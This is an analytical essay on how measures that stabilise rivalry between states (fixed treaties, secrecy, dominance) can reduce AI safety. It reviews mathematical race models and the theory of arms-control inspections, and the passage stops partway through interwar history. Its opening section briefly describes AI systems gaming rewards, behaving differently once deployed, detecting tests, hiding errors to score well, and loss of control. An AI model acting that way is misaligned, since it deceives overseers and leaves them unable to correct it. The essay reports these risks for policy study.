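# When geopolitical stability makes advanced AI less safe

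## What stability, safety and security mean here

Governments fear that competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to an arms race or a war, and geopolitical stability means avoiding both. They also fear that an AI system might do serious harm its makers never intended, which AI safety aims to prevent, and that a rival state or a criminal group might steal the system, which security aims to prevent. Progress towards one of these goals usually helps with the others, but sometimes it gets in their way. A treaty that eases tension between two rivals can also hold both of them to a method of testing AI that has stopped working, and the secrecy that keeps spies out of a laboratory also keeps out independent reviewers.

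Geopolitical stability means that rival states have little incentive to attack, escalate a crisis or start an arms race. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Security means protecting AI systems, and the knowledge behind them, from theft, spying and tampering.

### Frontier AI and how it can go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, a model consists of layers of connected units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain, and each connection has a strength. During training, the model processes huge amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the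 strengths when the model makes mistakes. The final strengths are stored as numbers called model weights. A thief can copy them like any other file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Training also takes a huge number of calculations on specialised chips, known as "compute". Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, which leaves room for misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two routes to misalignment, neither of which requires malice or consciousness. In the first, developers train a model with rewards that stand in for what they want, and a capable model often finds some other way to collect the reward. In the second,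 a model behaves well in training but acts differently once people use it. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and developers cannot see which of them the model has. Good test results do not rule out this second route, because frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested.

Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the international report's definition, which covers both cases where people could regain control only at enormous cost and cases where they never could. These differ greatly, because people can recover from the first kind and change the policy that led to it. The likelihood of loss of control remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance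 of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The idea of stability comes from nuclear strategy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even enemies share military interests. According to Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), they gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is an agreement between rivals, sometimes unwritten, to limit what they build, test or deploy. It need not leave them with fewer weapons. In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling described it as an extension of strategy "in the direction of collaboration with potential enemies".

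Schelling and Halperin worried most about the advantage of striking first. Suppose each of two states could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Even if both prefer peace, each has a reason to attack in a crisis, because it expects the other to attack if it waits. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* how what Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could produce a war between two peaceful states. Crisis stability is the absence of this incentive to strike first. States can strengthen it by relying on weapons that would survive an attack, so that neither side gains much by attacking first.

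Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build more or better weapons out of fear of a first strike. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) treats it and crisis stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire its weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over several years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. The news seems to have contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

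"Strategic stability" also has looser meanings. Acton notes that some people use it for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and others for generally peaceful and harmonious relations. The narrow meaning is more useful for AI, provided it counts AI programmes among the things a rival may fear. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, likewise use "stability" mostly for the risk of conflict between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives one reason to include AI: a lead in AI may help a state build still better AI, until others can no longer catch up. States would then want assurances that a rival's AI work will not undermine their nuclear deterrents or upset the balance of power.

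### Each goal can fail alone

If two rival states have AI systems that do what their developers intend, and no spy has entered their laboratories, their AI is safe and secure. The situation is still unstable if one state comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other's AI will soon be able to find its missile submarines, because it then has a reason to attack while its deterrent still works. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever it can really do.

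Safety can fail even when the world is stable and security is strong. Suppose a company keeps a new model for its own research, a practice known as internal deployment. The company guards the model well, and no rival has stolen anything or feels threatened. But the model has learned to earn good scores by hiding its errors, and it carries those errors into the next system it helps to build.

Security can fail on its own, for example when a criminal group copies the weights of a model with no unintended goals. The developer has lost its secret, but the model still behaves as designed and no government has gained a reason to strike. Deliberate misuse by the thieves would be a separate harm. In some cases theft might even calm a rivalry. Rendall and colleagues mention the argument that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived.

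### How stability can cost safety

Strategists noticed long ago that stability in one area can cause problems in another. Jervis discusses what the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the stability-instability paradox. If neither superpower can gain from an all-out nuclear attack, the threat of one no longer does much to deter smaller attacks. Jervis thought that people overstated the problem, since a small war can always grow into a large one by accident. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* raises a different conflict, between stability among the superpowers and the effort to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. With AI, geopolitical stability may reduce safety.

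| Measure | What it stabilises | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement with fixed technical terms | The arms race: each side knows what the other may build | The terms go out of date, and an unsafe practice stays in place |
| Secrecy about models and facilities | A crisis: an attacker cannot count on destroying the programme | Outside reviewers cannot find faults |
| Lasting dominance by one state or a few | Both: no rival is strong enough to attack or to race | Nobody can make the dominant power correct its mistakes |

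Arms control agreements become outdated as the technology they cover changes. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, warned that any prohibition based on detailed technical analysis may soon be obsolete. Two states might outlaw very accurate missile guidance because it helps an attacker, then discover that mobile missiles, which are stabilising because they are hard to destroy, depend on that guidance. Yet according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who favour arms control for the sake of stability have tended to see agreements as fixed commitments and to think it a mistake to revise them. That view is reasonable if the agreement is meant to let each side predict the other.

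An AI agreement could use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes an upper limit on training computation as the standard case and points out that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation when models are used. A limit could therefore stay in force, with both sides complying, while models below it became as dangerous as those it was meant to stop.

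The same could happen to a compulsory safety test. Once models can recognise the test, passing it is little proof that they are safe. But a government that asks to replace the test reopens negotiation of the whole agreement, and its rival may suspect that it wants to leave. The treaties that Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, offer little guidance because they mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave, and none sets criteria for when the treaty itself should end.

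Secrecy protects the peace more directly, because an attacker who does not know where a target is cannot be sure of destroying it. Schelling's essay raised the possibility that rivals might welcome certain kinds of secrecy for this reason. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealing AI facilities among the ways to deter an attack on them. Sarah Kreps, however, in the same volume, sees uncertainty about a rival's progress as the main source of instability, so secrecy may not calm rivals. Concealment also shuts out people who might notice something wrong with a model. They already have little information, since developers keep much of what they know about their systems proprietary. A government that classified the work could exclude even an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

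Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires. Openness also carries risks. Parties to an agreement need verification, which means ways to check that the others comply. The transparency-security tradeoff is that an inspection proving compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit.

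Dominance is the most drastic stabilising measure. A state that got far ahead in AI might end war between great powers by leaving no rival able to fight it, which Rendall and colleagues describe as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In a milder version, a small club of leading states would control everyone else's access to advanced chips. Either could bring entrenchment, in which a distribution of power or a set of rules becomes very hard to change. Entrenchment threatens course correction, the ability to notice that a policy or system is harmful and change it. If the dominant state relies on a misaligned system, no competitor runs a different one whose better results would expose the mistake, and no outsider can insist on a change. A long calm may also make people careless. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AI would make people complacent, much as decades without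 nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

### Why calmer rivals usually build safer AI

The opposite case, which starts with competition between developers, is at least as strong. Testing takes time, and some precautions make a model slower or less useful. Because of this safety-performance tradeoff, a developer that takes more precautions may fall behind one that takes fewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this competitive pressure among companies and notes that much of the harm from AI falls on people outside them. The pressure is greater between states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of what they have built. They expect such a race to weaken both safety practices and the regulation of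 them, and to push AI into military decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis.

An enforceable agreement can turn careful testing from a disadvantage into an advantage. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international rules about what safe development requires. Suppose that thorough testing delays a new model by three months. Without a rule, a careful developer falls three months behind competitors that skip the testing. If breaking the rule would hurt those competitors more than the delay, they wait too, and a developer that already tests thoroughly starts with an advantage. Better relations also make it easier to share safety methods. Hatz cites Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that help with the more complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

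A stabilising measure therefore affects safety in two ways. It reduces the pressure to hurry, and it changes what people can inspect, revise or oppose. Stability usually makes AI safer, but it makes AI less safe when the second effect does more harm than the first does good. This is likely when a measure hides or freezes a great deal but relieves little pressure, as when both sides classify their AI work and keep racing at full speed.

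A race can also be both stable and fast. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people can. Kreps sees the long, ambiguous period before it arrives as the dangerous time, so a quicker and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage answers that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and says this is already visible in the commercial sector. If Kreps is right about stability and Brundage is right about safety, a quicker race would be more peaceful but less safe.

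### What kinds of evidence exist

No state has yet lived under a binding treaty that limits frontier AI. The agreements Finke discusses are proposals, so much of the evidence about their effects is indirect. Mathematical models of technology races show what follows from stated assumptions. They have drawn attention to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. Strategic arguments are used to infer what a rational rival would do, while scenario exercises show what some actual people do when they play a rival without the threat of a real war. The conduct of AI companies is evidence about real frontier models, but it comes from firms, not states. The texts of agreements record what governments and companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. Studies of political regimes concern entrenched power in general, mostly from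 before AI mattered to it.

Nuclear history offers the richest record of stabilising measures in use, but critics have many objections to drawing lessons for AI from it. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that do so, sets out the main ones. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy; private companies do much of the development of AI; and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ. That is a fair defence, within limits. A nuclear case can show that a stabilising measure once made a dangerous technology less safe, but it can't show how often the same would happen with AI.

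## What mathematical models of technology races show

A mathematical model lets researchers change one condition of a race and hold the rest constant. Parity is a good condition to test. Arms control often seeks it because evenly matched states can expect to gain less from a war, but that doesn't mean they will build a dangerous technology carefully.

### Why an even race can be the most dangerous

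*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a team with a capability lead of 1 could take complete precautions and still tie with a rival that takes none.

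The model's last parameter is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1, or full enmity, considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams have full enmity and know each other's capabilities, which are 1.0 and 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score, capability minus safety, is 0.4. The laggard can beat that by cutting its own safety to 0.05, which gives it a score of 0.45. Its AI would then have a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the laggard prefers a 5 percent chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.5. It has no reason to go lower, because the laggard cannot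 overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. The probability of disaster is then 0.5. If the laggard's capability were 0.9, the leader would lower its safety to 0.1 for the same reason, and the probability of disaster would be 0.9.

The general rule follows from the laggard's two options. If the leader has safety *s* and a lead of Δ, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard gains nothing by overtaking when *s* − Δ is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which means when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

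| Lead | Chance of disaster at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

Better relations make every race in the table safer, but help least when the race is close. An arms-control agreement that evened the race between two bitter rivals without reducing their hostility would put them in the most dangerous part of the table.

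In the 2013 model, extra competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Both results support concentrating development in fewer hands. But the 2013 model ends when one team wins, so it leaves out the harm that could follow if nobody were able to correct a lone winner's mistakes.

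### When the laggard is the greater danger

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race between bitter rivals can be safer. In their model, two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state may wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

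When the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first, the laggard has only a primitive version of the technology, which it barely understands. In one numerical example, using that version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, and the risk falls to 1 percent. A state that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with primitive technology will gamble while it is behind and become more careful when it catches up.

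The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the less capable technology ends the race. When the product is no more than twice the risk of a careful attempt, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk at all. When it is somewhat larger, the laggard waits but two equals do not, so catching up raises the risk. Only above a further threshold does the laggard gamble, and then catching up lowers it. (These are sufficient conditions, and they also require that technical progress be either slow or fast enough.)

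Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite answer for bitter rivals because of three assumptions. Each team chooses only once, so none can wait and learn. The highest score always wins, so a weaker team that cannot overtake has no effect on the outcome, however careless it is. Finally, a given level of safety slows every team by the same amount. In the later model, a state that is behind can win by luck, either state's attempt can end in disaster, and knowledge makes a given level of performance safer. Catching up then gives the laggard an alternative to gambling, whereas in the earlier model it only puts pressure on the leader. In both models, a laggard with no real chance of winning is harmless.

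Frontier AI resembles the later model at least in that a company that comes second still trains and uses its system, so its carelessness matters too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in a race. Pairs of participants competed without knowing when the race would end. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised the risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and the study attributes unsafe development partly to fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. However, only a winner could suffer the setback, so nobody endangered an opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play the same game. The models followed more extreme policies than the people had,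 which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for governments.

In a newer model, parity has another advantage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a sprint). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed rate, slower than a sprint. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge covers. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Under a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, two firms that are level at the limit of safety knowledge advance with it. A firm that is behind always sprints, while the leader may wait for it to catch up, so joint restraint begins only when the firms are level.

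Whether pacing can last depends on the danger of racing, measured as a constant rate of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no firm would gain by changing on its own. Pacing forever cannot be an equilibrium if the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing forever cannot be one if the danger is above (1 − *g*)α. Between these cutoffs, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would do better if they both paced, but a firm that slows down alone against a rival committed to sprinting is worse off. Two identical pairs of firms could therefore behave differently, one pair pacing and the other racing, because of what each firm expects its rival to do.

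### How rivals can use up a safety improvement

Risk compensation can make a technical advance in safety increase the chance of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster per attempt, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. At most, they use a weaker version, with a 5 percent risk, if they draw level. If the powerful version's risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it only when level. Below about 17 percent, they use it at every stage.

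Now suppose that engineers reduce the risk of an attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent. States that never made such attempts now make them immediately, and in this example the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements do lower that chance, because the states cannot become any more reckless. But even if the risk of an attempt fell to 8 percent, the chance of disaster would still be about 9 percent, more than double the starting figure.

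Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version of the technology, in which case any safety improvement reduces the risk of disaster. Calmer rivals show more restraint, which an improvement can lead them to abandon, so it must be larger before it lowers the risk. In this model, lower enmity never raises the risk, but partial progress in safety may help least where relations are fairly good. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until these are good enough to cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

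In the model of pacing firms, this advice depends on the kind of improvement. If a disaster becomes less likely at a given distance beyond the safety limit, racing becomes more attractive, which is risk compensation again. But if safety knowledge advances faster, the limit itself moves faster, and firms that respect it give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this faster progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Research that helps developers learn sooner how to build the next system safely should therefore be less likely to backfire than research that makes it less dangerous to build that system too early.

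### What happens when rivals know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could increase the danger. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 percent, because teams that discover they are closely matched cut their precautions. At lower enmity, the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when both are public.

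In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races that the better performer does not always win. They add a parameter, decisiveness (*m*), which sets how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 model, in which the better performer always wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know only their own capabilities and for states that do not know even those. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at the extreme of high decisiveness than at the extreme of low decisiveness.

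Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader faces little threat, but states that turn out to be close cut their precautions to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In an indecisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, so revealing capabilities mostly helps, by discouraging weak states from taking risks. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs this benefit. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, revealing capabilities starts to do more harm than good at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. If the loser also tests a dangerous system, risk rises whatever the states know, because each bears less of the harm from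 its own carelessness.

Historical cases make these effects somewhat plausible. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States had no reliable figures, believed itself far behind and built rapidly. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. But information can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, proof that the rivals were close made Washington hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, however, and most of them show states spending more or building faster rather than dropping precautions.

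When rivals can respond to each other, information also lets them make restraint conditional. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that learn of each other's progress only after a delay, when a new model leaves the laboratory. A firm that secretly sprints through the delay builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times its length before its rival reacts. If safety knowledge advances at half the speed of a sprint (*g* = 1/2), a year of concealment gives the firm a lead equal to six months of sprinting. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to shorten it.

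However, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster could leave both firms worse off if they only partly trust each other. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because stopping first achieves nothing. As news speeds up, a firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop. When trust is moderate, this temptation to wait can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only still faster detection restores it.

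These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 and 2023 models, a state learns how strong its rival is before making a single choice. In the two 2026 models, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can change course in response. An agreement to disclose conduct but not capability would capture more of the benefit of sharing information, if inspectors could check the first without revealing the second.

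### Paying a rival not to race

A leader can also give a laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up research towards a transformative AI that would bring a lasting advantage. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing. The leader can pursue the AI without competition, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one side is trying things for the first time.

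Whether the pact holds depends on how far the leader is ahead. In the main example, it holds when the lead is two discoveries. At a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it. This range changes with the benefits of ordinary advances in AI. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are very large, no gap will work.

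High stakes can help the pact hold. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Money cannot always replace shared knowledge. A leader that pays its rival to stop advancing keeps pulling ahead until it has no reason to go on paying, and a rival that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In some versions, the pact survives even when one side cannot observe whether the other is cheating.

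Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is imperfect, since some studies they cite found that states which received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so the claim that a pact would reduce corner-cutting rests on a separate argument. That argument is reasonable, because a leader with no close competitor has more time to test.

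Fear of catastrophe might be enough to make states hold back without a bargain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapt the 2013 model to two states that must choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In their version, a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. When the harm from a catastrophe is low and the states are nearly level, both race. When the harm is high enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, in some cases each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Making catastrophe worse resembles lowering enmity in the 2013 model, where enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

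*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which rivals deploy an AI early even though they expect a net loss, and this region grows as the potential catastrophe becomes more severe. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what a state expects to happen if it waits. A worse catastrophe gives a state more reason to wait if waiting would prevent it, but if a rival will deploy anyway and the harm falls on everyone, a state that waits suffers the same harm and also loses the prize. Warnings about AI risk may therefore not change a government's policy unless it also has some assurance about how its rival will behave.

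### Quantities that nobody has measured

Policy institutes now use such models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, treats the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic games. But the quantities that determine the models' results have no agreed real-world values. A lead of 0.5 in the 2013 model means half the speed lost by taking complete precautions, and no one knows how much complete precautions would slow frontier AI development, or whether they are possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. Roussel and colleagues use a 15 percent risk estimated from surveys of expert opinion, and they simplify by assuming that a pause removes all risk.

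Enmity is no easier to estimate, and full enmity is probably unrealistic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a model that treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. It lists this assumption among its main limitations, since states would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. The paper notes that a milder view of defeat could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because a state would mind losing the resulting race less, even though lower enmity makes a race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

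Several models also allow more than one outcome from the same starting point. Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, but real governments might not reach it. They warn against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest reducing hostility may work better. Helping a laggard catch up would lower the risk on one side of their threshold and raise it on the other, and nobody knows which side the United States and China are on.

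## What the theory of inspections shows

Models of technology races suggest that rivals find restraint easier if each can see whether the other is still holding back. Inspectors could check this, but they would also see things unrelated to the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this exposure is the main reason states so rarely limit their weapons.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that could foresee the result of an arms race would both do better to agree on that result and keep the money. People often blame the lack of such agreements on the fear of cheating, but a state can show that it is not cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse them.

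### What a deal without inspections requires

In the model, a monitoring state and a suspect state divide something valuable, such as disputed territory, in each of many periods. The monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own weapons, or offers the suspect a share. If the suspect accepts, it can then secretly try to build a new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it immediately, and the suspect can use its new strength to demand more. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state may or may not find out, but it never has a false alarm.

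Without a deal, the suspect keeps trying to arm, and the monitoring state either puts up with this or responds. Under a deal, the suspect promises not to arm and receives a larger share, which it loses if the monitoring state catches it cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
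| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| *k* | Cost of an attempt | 0.05 |
| *S* | Surplus: what the two states together save by making a deal | 1 |
| *G* | Gain from arming: what the suspect could get from a conflict once armed, minus what it would get if the deal collapsed first | 5 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects a failed attempt | At least 0.38 |

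The right-hand side of the formula is the temptation to cheat, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.40. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The monitoring state can offer the suspect at most the whole surplus, and a cheater loses it if the weapon works or if a failed attempt is discovered. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.40 when τ is about 0.38.

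The required chance of detection rises steeply if the suspect can arm faster, reaching 93 percent when λ is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The required chance also depends on what would happen without a deal. Coe and Vaynman's proofs show that a surplus of 1 makes sense only if the two states would otherwise come into conflict. If the monitoring state would tolerate the arming instead, a deal would save only the losses from repeated attempts, about 0.26 here, leaving less to reward the suspect with.

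### What inspections add

Spies and satellites sometimes detect enough by themselves. When they don't, the suspect can raise τ by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned nothing except whether the suspect was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But a team that checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

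A deal with inspections must therefore meet the detection condition, with payoffs that reflect the exposure, and also a security condition:

1 + δ*O* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *O* is what the monitoring state would get from a conflict while the suspect was still open to inspection. *W* is what the suspect would get from a conflict once armed, and *V* is what it would get if it expelled the inspectors and then failed to arm. The 1 on the left is the value of the disputed thing in the current period, and the right-hand side is its value over all periods, which is 10 in the example. If the two states' alternatives to the deal add up to more than the right-hand side, no division of the disputed thing can satisfy both states.

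Suppose that a conflict without inspections would give the monitoring state 7 and the suspect 2, and destroy the remaining 1. The weapon would raise the suspect's payoff from 2 to 7. With these values, which fit the earlier example, the security condition holds only if *O* is at most about 7.56, meaning that inspections improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict by no more than about 0.56.

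Suppose that spies alone give a 20 percent chance of detection, and inspectors can raise it. If each increase of 10 percentage points also shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from the suspect to the monitoring state, a deal is possible at any level of detection between about 41 and 76 percent. If each increase shifts 0.3 instead, detection must reach 47 percent to deter the suspect, but above 39 percent the inspections are too dangerous for the suspect to accept, so no deal is possible even though both states would be better off with one.

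### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The places they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger of agreeing to the inspectors' latest request. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

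Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance with the naval treaties without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany. But Britain feared inspections would reveal how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

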